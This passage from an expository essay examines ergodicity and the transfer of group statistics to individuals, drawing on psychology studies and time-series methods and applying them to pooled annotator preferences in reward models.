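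The left side of the equation is the covariance across people at one time. The right side adds the covariance of people's averages and the mean of their within-person covariances. The equation holds for a single column only if each person's deviation that day is an independent draw from their usual deviations. *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* (Hamaker, 2024) uses the same multilevel view to explain what a correlation across people means when ergodicity fails.

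Replacing $v$ with $u$ gives the same equation for variance, which also applies to votes. If a choice of $A$ counts as 1 and a choice of $B$ as 0, and 60% of choices go to $A$, the variance across people is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. All of this is within-person variation if everyone chooses $A$ 60% of the time, and between-person variation if each person always makes the same choice. If half the group chooses $A$ 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the between-person variance is 0.09 and the within-person variance is 0.15. Only the total can be estimated from one vote per person, not how it divides into these two parts.

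The two terms can also have opposite signs. Let $u$ be how strongly someone prefers a detailed answer to a brief one, and $v$ how strongly they prefer a chatty answer to a plain one, both as reward differences. Suppose that people who usually want detail usually dislike chat, and that the covariance of people's averages is −0.6. Suppose also that each person wants more of both on unhurried days, with a within-person covariance of +0.2. A survey on one day then finds

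$$-0.6 + 0.2 = -0.4$$

although the relation is positive within every single person. The correlations can be further apart still. If each variable has a variance of 0.75 between people and 0.25 within them, the correlation is −0.4 in the survey and +0.8 within each person.

Suppose Ana wants detail 0.5 more than she usually does. Based on the within-person figures, her liking for chat should be about 0.4 above its usual level. A developer who applied the survey's slope of −0.4 to her would expect it to be 0.2 below, and might remove the chat on a day when she would enjoy it. Although the slope is wrong for following one person, it is still right for comparing strangers. If a new user's liking for detail is 0.5 above the group average, and nothing else is known about them, the best guess is that their liking for chat is 0.2 below the group average.

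Real data contain such reversals too. Borsboom and Haslbeck give the standard example of typing. People make more errors when made to type faster, but fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they are more skilled. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans and behaviour from over 4,000 people and found that associations between the two across people were reversed within individuals.

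The within-person covariance of +0.2 is itself a mean, so individuals may differ from it. Half the group could have a covariance of +0.5 and the other half −0.1. If everyone had the same averages, the first term of the equation would be zero, but the survey figure would describe each person only if their within-person covariances were also equal.

### Molenaar's argument

Molenaar argues that group results transfer to individuals only if the process is ergodic, and that psychological processes almost never are. If both premises are true, group results almost never transfer, and psychologists who want to know about individuals have to study each person over time.

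He supports the second premise by observing that learning, development, habituation and adaptation all involve growth or decline, which rules out stationarity. This is persuasive for long periods but less so for short ones. Hamaker and Schuurman think some processes may be approximately stationary over a particular period. They are more doubtful about homogeneity, because repeated measurements often show people varying around different averages. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus reached a similar conclusion in 2018 after testing several datasets.

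The second premise is probably true, but partly because ergodicity is such a strict condition. Voelkle and colleagues describe a study in which researchers infer anxiety from nervousness, sweating and trembling. One participant with Parkinson's disease, whose trembling is unrelated to anxiety, is enough to break the equivalence between group and individual patterns. A million people who all follow the same process would stop being an ergodic population if one person who follows a different process joined them. So we can know that a process is not ergodic and still know very little about how far the group result is from a typical member's, which is usually what matters in practice.

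### Sufficient but not necessary

The first premise, that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic, is weaker. Adolf and Fried objected to it in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a 2019 letter replying to Fisher and his co-authors. Ergodicity guarantees that group findings apply to individuals, but some findings apply without it.

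The covariance equation shows that a group pattern can hold for every member even when the process is not ergodic. Suppose everyone has a within-person covariance of +0.2, and people's averages on the two variables differ but are uncorrelated. The process is not homogeneous, so it is not ergodic, but the covariance across people is still $0 + 0.2 = 0.2$, which is correct for every person. Rankings can hold for each person under even weaker conditions. If everyone prefers $A$ to $B$, the group's ordering of the two is correct for each person, however much the strength of their preferences differs.

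The disagreement is partly about which group results must also hold for each person. Voelkle and colleagues, whom Adolf and Fried cite in support, themselves call homogeneity and stationarity necessary. But they mean necessary for full equivalence, in which every mean, variance and covariance is the same for every person and every occasion, and that is true almost by definition. A particular result, such as the sign of one covariance or the order of two answers, may not need the same conditions.

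Molenaar went further in 2015, writing that there is "no lawful relation" between variation across people and variation within them when either condition fails. *Statistics is not measurement* similarly claims that differences between individuals are uninformative about variation within individuals. Both claims are too strong, because the covariance equation is a lawful relation between the two levels and holds without homogeneity. But a survey supplies only one number, and the equation has two unknowns. *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) uses simulations to illustrate that within-person processes can be independent of between-person differences. That independence is a good reason not to infer one from the other, but additional knowledge about either term still narrows down the other.

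Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that the direct inference from group to individual generally fails, but defend an indirect one. Researchers relied largely on comparisons between people to discover that smoking causes cancer, although cancer develops inside individuals. A theory of a process inside individuals usually has implications for data both within and between people, so evidence of one kind can rule out theories about the other. In the typing example, a theory in which typing faster reduces accuracy and practice improves both would explain why the correlation between speed and accuracy is negative within people and positive between them. Someone who has only the survey can't choose between theories that predict the same survey results, but can discard those that the results contradict.

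*Beyond Structure and Change*, a paper on intellectual development, takes the middle position that an average growth curve may describe a population well without necessarily describing any child well. Similarly, a pooled reward difference can describe a group's vote without necessarily describing any voter's preferences.

### Conditional ergodicity

Voelkle and colleagues changed the question from whether the two levels match to what stops them from matching. If researchers can identify the causes and control for them, what remains may be ergodic. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* defines this conditional ergodicity as both homogeneity and stationarity in the remaining structure. The controls can be stable facts about people, such as a medical condition, or things that change over time, such as the season.

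Voelkle's team tested the idea on simulated data from 100 people on 80 occasions, comparing each person's scores over time with the group's scores on each occasion. In one simulation, half the people had a variance of 4 and the other half a variance of 1, so the group's overall variance of about 2.5 was correct for nobody. The two sets of scores differed significantly in 37% of the 8,000 comparisons. Once the model treated the two halves as separate groups, this fell to 1.1%, about the rate expected by chance at the significance level the researchers used. In another simulation, everyone's mean rose steadily, which violated stationarity instead. Removing the trend reduced the share of significant differences from 90% to 0.9%.

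The researchers knew the causes in these simulations because they had built them in. A Berlin study used real data from 101 young adults, who rated how attentive, interested and alert they felt at each of 100 daily sessions. Of the 10,100 comparisons between one person's ratings over time and the group's ratings at one session, all but two showed a significant difference.

| Controls, added one after another | Comparisons with no significant difference |
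|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| Each person's own average | 31% |
| Carry-over from one session to the next | 42% |
| Separate models for men and women | 53% for men, 54% for women |

Voelkle and colleagues say this result can be seen as a glass half full or half empty. One woman's pattern never matched the group's, while another's matched at nearly every session. The true degree of equivalence is probably lower than 54%, because a comparison can also be non-significant when there is too little data to detect a difference.

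Subtracting each person's average, the first control in the table, removes the stable differences in taste that a developer might want to know about. It allows comparison of how people vary around their usual level, but not of what they usually like. It also requires repeated measurements of each person, so it cannot provide conditional ergodicity when there is only one judgement per person. Controlling for language, profession or the wording of the instructions does not require repeated measurements, but it helps only if people who share these characteristics or conditions also share their preferences.

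Adolf and Fried mention study design as a second way to control for differences. In a clinical trial, random assignment balances the unmeasured differences between the treated and untreated groups, so the estimated effect holds for the average person if it is stable over time. But this average person may not exist. An average effect of +1 could come from an effect of +3 in half the patients and −1 in the other half. Assigning answer pairs to annotators at random has the same limitation. It stops the results from depending on who judged which pairs, but the annotators still differ.

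Equivalence can also be partial, with only some features of a process shared. According to *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, height and weight go together at both levels, since taller people are typically heavier and a growing child also gains weight. The paper counts them as ergodic only if the two correlations are identical. The direction of a relation can therefore transfer when its strength does not. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) describes another partial form, in which questionnaire answers reflect people's underlying states in the same way for everyone and at all times, although the states themselves behave differently from person to person.

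Annotators may fail to meet even this condition. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, observes that annotators use a 0–100 rating scale differently. Two people can like an answer equally, yet one rates it 60 and the other 80. The paper argues that pooling such ratings fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator. Differences in these ratings may reflect how people use the scale rather than what they prefer, so rescaling each person's ratings could show that they agree.

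### The two conditions in a reward model

For a reward model, each cell of the table holds one person's reward difference between two particular answers on one occasion. The standard model assumes homogeneity, but Liu and colleagues say annotators may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) addresses stationarity. It argues that annotations reflect stable preferences only to varying degrees, depending on the task, the content and the annotator, and that the field has no tools yet for telling how far a given annotation reflects a stable preference.

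The two conditions protect different inferences from today's pooled choices.

| | To one member's choices today | To the group's choices next year | To one member's choices in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only homogeneity fails | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Only stationarity fails | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Both fail | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

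When six people in ten always choose $A$ and the rest always choose $B$, only homogeneity fails. The pooled model will predict next year's vote just as accurately as this year's, but its reward difference of 0.41 won't fit any individual in either year.

Stationarity is the only condition that fails if everyone changes in the same way at the same time. Suppose that all annotators choose a flattering answer over a plain one 80% of the time in January, but tire of flattery and choose it only 40% of the time by December. A model fitted to January's judgements has a reward difference of 1.39, which is correct for every annotator that month. By December the correct figure is −0.41. If a developer pools equal numbers of judgements from the two months, the flattering answer wins 60% of them and the reward difference is 0.41 again. This time the figure is wrong for every annotator in both months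 because their preferences changed in between. Recording the dates of the judgements would reveal the mistake, but recording the annotators' names would not.

If both conditions fail, some people may move from $A$ to $B$ while equally many move the other way, so the vote stays at 60% from one year to the next. A steady group result is therefore no evidence that individual preferences are stable. Ergodicity among the annotators also wouldn't guarantee that the group pattern holds for each of the finished system's users, who may come from a different population.

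Conditional ergodicity suggests a remedy that does not require a separate model for each person. For example, a reward model fitted to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements could avoid averaging over the two by taking the labelling instruction as an input. If people who received the same instruction also chose $A$ with the same probability, and that probability stayed constant over time, the model would describe each of them without needing to identify them. If they still differed, it would describe only the average for each instruction, which might not match anyone in the group.

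## What repeated measurement of the same people has shown

Group statistics can describe most people fairly well even when a process fails the strict conditions for ergodicity. To find out how well, researchers need data from many people on many occasions, so that they can compare differences between people with changes in each person over time.

### One dataset read in two directions

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, made this comparison with six existing datasets, each covering 63 to 535 people. (The abstract's "87–94 participants" matches none of the samples in the method section.) Five were diary studies. In one of them, 78 people, 43 of whom had anxiety or depression, rated feelings such as fear and worry on a 0–100 slider four times a day for 30 days. The sixth contained heart recordings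 from a sleep study.

The researchers used the same ratings twice. For each of the 78 people in the anxiety and depression sample, they calculated the correlation between, say, fear and avoidance of activities across that person's ratings, of which there were about 130. Then they took one rating from each person and calculated the correlation across the 78 people, and repeated this for 78 occasions. They made nine comparisons of this kind across the six datasets, including these five:

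| Measures | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Spread among people (SD) | Spread expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Positive and negative mood, daily for 100 days | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Positive and negative mood, ten times a day for six days (patients with depression) | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 | 0.12–0.17 |
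| Calmer kinds of positive and negative mood, three times a day for 30 days | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates how much people's correlations would differ if everyone had the same true correlation. It uses the approximation $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{T-1}$, where $r$ is the average within-person correlation and $T$ is the number of ratings per person.

Fisher and colleagues judged that the two averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons, all of which concerned the correlation between positive and negative mood. Where they disagreed, the correlation within people was weaker, partly because the correlation across people also includes stable differences between them. By the formula on Hamaker's web page *cross sectional correlation*, if stable differences made up half the variance of both fear and avoidance, people's average fear and average avoidance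 would have to correlate at 0.69 to produce the observed correlation of 0.46 across people.

Measurement error probably also contributes to the gap between 0.46 and 0.23, since a single slider rating is a rough measure of how afraid someone is. In *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis* (2024), a study of self-compassion in 211 people, the average within-person relation between two parts of the questionnaire was 0.16 in the raw scores but 0.37 in a model that allowed for measurement error.

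### The "two to four times" figure

The paper's best-known result, that variance was "two to four times larger within individuals than within groups", is easy to misread because it compares standard deviations of correlations, not variances. The correlation between fear and avoidance had a standard deviation of 0.23 across people and 0.11 across occasions.

The second number measures how much a group's correlation varies between occasions, and it shrinks as the group grows. If that variation were due only to chance, the number would have been about a tenth as large with 7,800 people instead of 78. The ratio would then have been ten times larger, even though the people differed from one another no more.

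Fisher and colleagues also calculate that only 68% of individual correlations fall in a range that, based on the group data, should contain 99.7% of them. This is a fair warning against treating a group's margin of error as a range for individuals, but it doesn't show how much individuals differ. The spread among people, after subtracting sampling error, is a better measure of that.

### How much of the individuality is sampling error

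People measured for a short time look more different from one another than they really are. *Challenges in measuring individual differences of brain function* (2025) illustrates this with a simulation of ten people whose true scores are known. Each person's score fluctuates between measurements, so the differences between the ten people change from one sample to the next. The more the scores fluctuate, the further the apparent differences can be from the true ones.

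Sampling error accounts for at most about a third of the variance among people's correlations in the diary studies. For fear and avoidance, the share is about 13%, which leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.21. It is about a fifth for the daily mood ratings and between a sixth and a third for the six-day diaries.

These estimates assume that successive ratings are independent, but they rarely are, because someone who is anxious at noon is often still anxious at three. Fisher and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after removing the carry-over from earlier ratings. The spread for fear and avoidance hardly changed, falling from 0.23 to 0.21. In the heart recordings, the spread in the correlation between heart rate and a breathing-related heart rhythm fell from 0.22 to 0.13, cutting the variance among people by about two-thirds.

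Fisher and colleagues wrote that some people showed no relationship between fear and avoidance. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, goes further, saying that a small portion had a negative correlation and so seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid. But with 130 independent ratings, someone whose true correlation is zero will usually show one between −0.17 and +0.17, so a slightly negative figure is weak evidence that the person's true correlation is negative. If true correlations follow a normal curve with the mean and spread estimated here, about one person in seven has a negative one, but the diaries are too short to tell reliably which people these are.

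For depressed mood and worry, the correlation within each person ranged from −0.11 to 0.89 and averaged 0.40. By the same calculation, only about 3% of true correlations would be below zero. A therapist who assumed that a patient worries more on days of lower mood would nearly always be right, but would overestimate the connection for most patients if they assumed it was as strong as the correlation across people, 0.71.

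### Personality and intelligence

Psychologists also use correlations to infer how a mind is organised. With factor analysis, they look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why answers to many questions rise and fall together. When they analyse differences between people, they typically find five dimensions of personality, the "Big Five". In 2009, Molenaar and Campbell applied factor analysis to repeated answers from single individuals. Lundh recounts that they found two, three or four dimensions depending on the person, and that these were connected to different questions in different people.

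This suggests that the Big Five describe how people differ, but not necessarily how any one person changes from day to day. The number of factors alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because sampling error can add or hide a factor even when everyone has the same structure.

Participants in the Berlin study whose attentiveness ratings Voelkle's team analysed also took nine cognitive tests at each session, over an average of 197 days. The tests covered perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory (memory for particular events or items, such as a list of words). *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* compares the correlations among the nine tests within each person with the correlations across people, measuring how much information is lost when one set replaces the other.

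The average distance from the between-person structure was 5.90. If everyone had shared that structure, sampling error would have produced an average of 0.85. Even for the person closest to the group, the 95% confidence interval had a lower bound of 1.93. For comparison, the researchers altered the between-person correlations to fit two rival theories of intelligence. Making the three abilities unrelated moved the structure by 0.80, and merging them into a single ability moved it by 11.36.

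The largest difference was in general intelligence, the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on the others. An index of how evenly the nine tests share a common factor, which has a maximum of 3, was 2.93 for the between-person data and 2.08 for the within-person data. The within-person figure fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed longer-term trends, such as improvement with practice. A person who is unusually quick one day may have an ordinary or poor memory that same day.

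Practice complicates the comparison because it changed what some tests measured. The working memory tests correlated between 0.82 and 0.96 with a separate test of reasoning before the 100 sessions, and between 0.50 and 0.68 afterwards. But when the researchers compared the individual structures with the between-person structure from after the sessions instead, the differences were even larger.

### Reversed signs in brain data

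Mistry and colleagues studied far more people, but for much less time each. The participants were children and adolescents, who performed a stopping task in a brain scanner. They pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to try not to press it when a stop signal appeared, on 60 of the 360 trials.

Among 4,423 participants, Mistry and colleagues found that the associations between brain activity and reaction time within a person, from trial to trial, differed widely from those across people's averages, and in places had opposite signs. Within a person, the association was clear in 13 of 14 brain networks. The exception was the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, where people's averages were still associated. The researchers found similar disagreements for three other measures, which they inferred from a computational model of the task. The reaction time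 result matters more here because it doesn't depend on that model being right.

The two analyses were less alike than Fisher's, though. To compare people, the researchers used the difference in brain activity between successful stops and ordinary button presses, but within each person they used how the signal varied with reaction time from trial to trial. This difference in measures may explain some of the disagreement. The within-person results are also averages over thousands of people, and the researchers found different patterns in those who adjusted their control well and those who adjusted it badly.

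### What "participants judged" means

Psychologists often report that participants in an experiment judged one thing to be better than another. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, asked 588 laypeople and 244 researchers how they understood such claims. Depending on the example, 81% or 88% of laypeople and 73% or 80% of researchers thought the claim was meant to describe more than half of the participants.

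McManus and colleagues then looked for published claims that did not fit most participants. They reanalysed open data from recent years until they had ten such papers, five on moral judgement and five on other social judgements. The share of participants who fitted the claims ranged from 3% to 50%. Because the researchers were looking for failures, these figures can't be used to estimate how often such claims fail in general.

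One of the ten papers, by two of the same researchers, reported that people think better of someone who helps a stranger than of someone who helps a cousin, but think worse of someone who helps a stranger *instead of* a cousin. In the reanalysis, 51% of participants showed the first preference and 55% the second, but only about 30% showed both. That was still the most common pattern, and the next most common fitted about 13% of participants.

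The lowest figure, 3 people out of 97, needs more caution. To fit the claim, a participant's ratings had to follow a particular order across four relationships, from fellow citizen to family member. Someone who ordered the four at random, without ties, would match it about 4% of the time. McManus and colleagues acknowledge that the group averages did not fully support the claim either.

The researchers also created datasets of 100 imaginary people in which the standard tests confirmed every part of a claim even though no individual fit it. They know of no real example that extreme.

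McManus and colleagues tested four versions of the objection that careless or confusing measurement hides a pattern most people share. Each test used the helping scenarios and had more than 1,200 participants. Practice with the rating scale changed the share of participants who fitted the claim from 24% to 27%, a difference that chance could explain. Showing people all the scenarios before they judged any lowered the share from 24% to 19%, and making the scenarios match in content lowered it to 17%. Allowing people to opt out of the scale made almost no difference.

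But these experiments could not rule out that people waver. Each participant in the original study judged each scenario only once, so the results, like a 60% vote for $A$, could come from fixed groups or from people who waver. If 51% of participants show one preference, 55% show another, and the two are unrelated, 28% will show both, which is close to the observed figure. McManus and colleagues accept that measurement error could make the true shares much higher or lower, and recommend many judgements per person in each condition.

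### When the group predicts a person better

Evidence that people differ doesn't settle whether to build a separate model for each person. The Berlin researchers made about 90,000 predictions of a person's score on one test from that person's scores on the other eight that day. Predictions based on the person's own correlations were the most accurate, followed by those based on the average within-person correlations, then those based on correlations across people. After the researchers removed trends, predictions from correlations across people were hardly ever better than guessing the person's usual score.

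The advantage of the personal models is less certain than this ranking suggests, because the paper describes no test on sessions held out of the fitting. A regression fitted to one person's sessions will match those sessions at least as well as one fitted to any other data, and over 101 sessions eight useless predictors would appear to explain about 8% of the variation. The second comparison is more trustworthy, because each person contributed only about 1% of the average within-person correlations. It shows that a model that pools how people vary around their own averages can be useful for individuals.

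An estimate from one person's data has sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. A group average is wrong by however much the person truly differs from it, and more data on the group will not reduce that error. In the fear and avoidance data, true within-person correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.21. Sampling error falls to that level after roughly 20 independent ratings. Only with more ratings than that are a patient's own data typically a better guide than the average within-person correlation. If people differed half as much, the break-even point would be nearer 80 ratings. A model that estimates dozens of quantities for each person can easily need more data than a diary provides, so a pooled model may predict better even when everybody is different.

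### From moods to choices between answers

None of these studies asked people to choose between an AI's answers, and some of the problems they found should be milder for choices. Lundh describes diary research in which people were rarely angry and happy in the same situation, yet average anger and average happiness were only slightly negatively correlated across people, because some people report every emotion more intensely. Comparing two answers largely avoids this problem, since someone who rates everything highly still has to pick one. McManus and colleagues recommend comparative questions for a similar reason, and suspect that group results differ less from individual results when people simply choose between two options.

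If 75% of annotators choose $A$ from a single pair of answers, "annotators preferred $A$" describes most of them on that occasion. But when a reward model has to be right about many pairs at once, as with the two helping scenarios, the share of people it describes on every pair can be much smaller. Suppose a pooled model sides with 75% of people on each of ten pairs. Only about 6% of people agree with it on all ten if dissent on one pair is unrelated to dissent on the others, but 75% do if the same people dissent every time. The average agreement rate is 75% in both cases, so developers who publish only that rate don't show which case applies.

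Choices also give less information than ratings on a slider. If a person has a 60% chance of choosing $A$, estimating that chance to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 independent judgements of the same pair. Annotators would remember their earlier answers, and practice might change their preferences, much as it changed what the Berlin tests measured.

A smaller experiment could still reveal a lot about the group. Suppose annotators judged the same pair 20 times each, far enough apart to forget their earlier choices. If everyone had a 60% chance of choosing $A$ each time, the share of times each person chose $A$ would have a standard deviation of 0.11 across annotators. If 60% of them always chose $A$ and the rest always chose $B$, it would be 0.49. Datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several people's judgements of each pair, but only one judgement per person. Collecting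 repeated judgements would mean asking the same annotators about the same pairs, or closely matched ones, on many different days.

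## Time-series methods for modelling one person

If the same annotators judged answers on many days, they would produce intensive longitudinal data, meaning many repeated measurements of the same people, often several a day for weeks. Psychologists have several methods for modelling each person from such data. They mostly apply these methods to moods, symptoms and test scores, but preferences would raise the same difficulties.

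All of these methods pool one person's measurements across occasions, much as a reward model pools judgments across annotators. Adolf and colleagues start with a model in which every parameter can differ for each person at each moment, and note that it cannot be estimated without imposing some pattern over time. A model of one person therefore usually assumes stationarity, at least for the weeks of the study.

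### Factor analysis of one person's scores

The psychologist Raymond Cattell developed P-technique, the factor analysis of one person's repeated scores, in the 1940s. A researcher might take someone's answers to 30 questions on each of 90 days, correlate the questions across the days, and summarise the correlations with a few factors:

$$y_t = \tau + \Lambda\,\eta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of answers on day $t$, $\tau$ is the list of baseline answers, and $\eta_t$ is the list of that day's scores on the factors. The loadings $\Lambda$ describe how strongly each answer depends on each factor, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the answers that the factors don't explain. Molenaar and Campbell used this kind of factor analysis to study single individuals' personality answers, as Lundh recounts.

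Thirty questions have 435 pairwise correlations. If the true correlations were all zero, about 22 would still fall outside the range −0.21 to +0.21 by chance in a sample of 90 independent days. P-technique can therefore find a large factor in three months of daily answers, but any small factors it finds are unreliable.

P-technique also ignores the order of the days, so shuffling them gives exactly the same factors. If worry on one day leads to poor sleep on the next, it can miss the connection. If someone gradually recovers from depression during the study, all their mood scores drift together and produce a strong factor that may have little to do with how their moods vary from day to day.

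Adolf and colleagues keep the equation for the answers and add a second one, which lets each day's factor scores depend on the previous day's:

$$\eta_t = \alpha + B\,\eta_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

The matrix $B$ describes the carry-over from one day to the next, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\zeta_t$ is the new change on day $t$. The model separates how a person's underlying state changes from how it shows up in their answers.

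### Vector autoregression

Vector autoregression applies the same idea directly to the measured variables:

$$y_t = c + \Phi\,y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Each entry on the diagonal of $\Phi$ measures how strongly a variable predicts itself on the next occasion. The other entries measure how strongly one variable predicts another on the next occasion, such as whether stress at noon predicts low mood at three. Correlations within $e_t$ capture connections between variables on the same occasion. Psychologists often draw the results as a network, with variables as points and coefficients as arrows.

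The number of parameters grows quickly with the number of variables. Six variables require 36 coefficients in $\Phi$, 6 constants, and 21 variances and covariances for $e_t$, or 63 in total. Twenty variables require 630. *Investigating the feasibility of idiographic network models* (2023) tested the method on simulated patients and found that with 75 or 100 time points, about as many as a clinic can collect, it could recover the overall shape of a network but missed many real links, especially links across time. The paper recommends using only about six variables with series of that length.

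*Relating stability of individual dynamical networks to change in psychopathology* cites earlier simulations to support a more optimistic position, that 90 measurements per person are enough. The two positions are closer than they look, because a network can be roughly right while many of its individual links are wrong. With 90 measurements, a coefficient typically has a standard error of at least about 0.1, so a true coefficient of 0.2 would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

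Even so, many published networks have been fitted to too little data. *Meeting the Bare Minimum* reviewed existing studies and found that they often fitted large networks to short series. It recommends simulating series of different lengths before a study begins, to find out how many occasions the model needs to detect real links and avoid overfitting.

Even a precise network may describe only the weeks in which the researchers collected the data. *From person-specific networks to personalized psychiatry* points out that relations between symptoms can change with medication, therapy or life events. It suggests one test of whether a network describes the person beyond those weeks, which is to compare two similar periods and require at least 80% of the key links to keep the same sign. That is a low bar if there are only a few key links. With five links, at least four would match about 19% of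 the time even if the signs were random.

### Multilevel dynamic models

A multilevel dynamic model gives each person their own coefficients but assumes that these come from a common distribution. People with little data then borrow strength from the rest of the group, which is known as partial pooling. A recent example is a model by Bhattacharya (2026), in *DTVEM-RE*, which in its simplest form follows one mood at a time:

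$$y_{it} \sim \mathcal N(a_i\,y_{i,t-1},\ \sigma_i^2), \qquad a_i \sim \mathcal N(\mu_a,\ \tau_a^2)$$

The coefficient $a_i$ measures how much person $i$'s mood carries over from one report to the next, and $\sigma_i$ measures how unpredictable the mood otherwise is. The group's average carry-over is $\mu_a$, and $\tau_a$ measures how much individuals vary around it. If $\tau_a$ is zero, everyone has the same carry-over.

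Bhattacharya fitted the model to 4,463 reports from 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression, with a median of 113 reports each. The model predicted the next report modestly better than the alternatives it was tested against. A more flexible statistical method gave similar estimates for each person, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, which makes it less likely that the choice of method produced the differences between patients. But both analyses used the same reports, so their agreement doesn't show that a patient's carry-over would be the same a year later.

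Bhattacharya also extended the model to the three previous reports. All nine estimates of $\tau$, for three moods at three time lags, had 90% intervals that excluded zero. This is weaker evidence that people differ than it sounds, because $\tau$ is a standard deviation and cannot be negative. An interval that leaves out 5% at each end will therefore exclude zero even if people barely differ.

The model treats successive reports as equally spaced, although they were about four hours apart during the day and 10 to 12 hours apart overnight. It also removes each person's average before fitting, so applying it to preferences would discard the stable part of someone's taste.

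More people can partly make up for fewer occasions. Schultzberg and Muthén (2018) studied this trade-off with simulations in *Number of Subjects and Time Points Needed for Multilevel Time-Series Analysis*. But extra people improve the estimate of the group's distribution more than the estimate of any one member. When each person has very few occasions, researchers sometimes don't estimate individual dynamics. *Networks of stress, affect and eating behaviour* used multilevel software but, for this reason, estimated only shared effects over time. A multilevel model therefore doesn't always contain a separate dynamic model of each person.

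### GIMME

Group Iterative Multiple Model Estimation, or GIMME, starts from individuals and looks for what they have in common. It uses vector autoregression with added paths between variables at the same moment, and chooses the paths in stages:

1. Fit a separate model to each person, usually containing only each variable's own carry-over. For every possible path, test whether adding it would significantly improve that person's fit.
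2. If a path would help more than 75% of people, add it to everyone's model, starting with the path that helps most. Repeat until no path qualifies, then drop any shared path that no longer matters for enough people.
3. Add personal paths to each individual's model until it fits well by at least two of four standard measures.

A shared path can differ in strength, or even in sign, from person to person. It can also be absent in some people, since up to a quarter of the group may receive a path that their own data do not support. A path that improves the model's fit for 70% of people falls below the 75% threshold, so GIMME has to find it separately for each person.

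In simulations with 25 people and 100 occasions each, GIMME found at least 96% of shared paths over time with a coefficient of 0.4, but only about a third of those with a coefficient of 0.2. When carry-over was strong and the shared same-moment paths were weak, GIMME found fewer personal paths as the series got longer. It found about two-thirds of the stronger personal paths over time with 50 occasions, a third with 250 and under a tenth with 500. The stopping rule is probably the cause, because in a long series a model with only the shared paths can already meet the standard for a good fit, and the search ends before it reaches the personal ones. GIMME also has trouble distinguishing an effect of stress on mood from an effect of mood on stress at the same moment, because adding either path improves the fit equally.

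*Daily Contributors of Tinnitus Loudness and Distress* applied a version of GIMME to data from 32 app users with at least 60 successive reports each. The paper shows the models for four of these users. Stress was associated with more distress about tinnitus for one, with less for another, and had no clear relation to it for the other two. An average over those four could easily have suggested that stress hardly matters. But with so few reports, a model of one person can also contain a link that would not appear in new data.

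### Checking whether a group structure fits its members

*Toward a Psychology of Individuals* (Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen, 2025) introduced the ergodicity information index, which measures how much information researchers lose when they use one group structure to represent everyone. The index can help them decide whether individual models are worth fitting.

The calculation compares a network for the whole group with networks for each person. *ergoInfo*, a page of Golino and Christensen's software manual, describes how the individual networks are first encoded using prime numbers. Each person gets a different prime, and each link gets the product of the primes of everyone who has it. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the product identifies exactly who has the link. The software then estimates the complexity of the coded networks, meaning the length of the shortest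 description that could reproduce them, and compares it with the complexity of the group network. If everybody has the same links, the individual networks add little information to the group network.

A separate test checks whether the index is higher than expected under ergodicity. Golino and Christensen's *boot.ergoInfo* generates artificial groups in which everyone starts with the group's network. For each person, it adds random noise of up to 0.10 to the links and rewires 20% to 40% of the network. If the real index is significantly higher than those of the artificial groups, the group structure loses important information about individuals. Otherwise, Golino and Christensen treat the process as ergodic.

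This definition of ergodicity is lenient because it allows substantial rewiring between people's networks. The noise range is also the same for every series length, so it may be too small for short series, where chance makes estimated networks differ by more than that.

Golino and colleagues applied the index to a personality dataset and a neuroscience dataset and found neither ergodic. They then grouped similar people together and found that some of the groups were ergodic. In the neuroscience data, two clusters corresponded to younger and older adults. This suggests that a developer might sometimes need a few models instead of one per person. The evidence would be stronger if the groups were also ergodic in new data, because clustering puts similar people together by design.

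Ergodic subspace analysis looks for the parts of a structure that are the same at both levels. It takes one covariance matrix for differences between people and another for changes within them, and works in four steps. It averages the two matrices, rescales the variables so that the average has equal variance in every direction, and finds the directions in which the two matrices differ most. Finally, it classifies each direction by the score

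$$\text{erg} = \frac{b-w}{b+w}$$

where $b$ is the variance between people in that direction and $w$ is the variance within them. A score of 1 means that people differ in this respect but do not change, and −1 means the reverse. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* suggests treating scores between −0.1 and 0.1 as ergodic.

The earlier example of detailed and chatty answers shows how this could help model preferences. Each taste had a variance of 0.75 between people and 0.25 within them, and the covariance of the two tastes was −0.6 between people and +0.2 within them. The analysis finds two directions. Wanting more of both detail and chat has a score of −0.5, so it varies mostly from day to day. Wanting detail instead of chat has a score of 0.93, so it is almost entirely a stable difference between people. A developer could learn once whether each user prefers detail or chat, but would have to keep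 checking how much of both the user wants.

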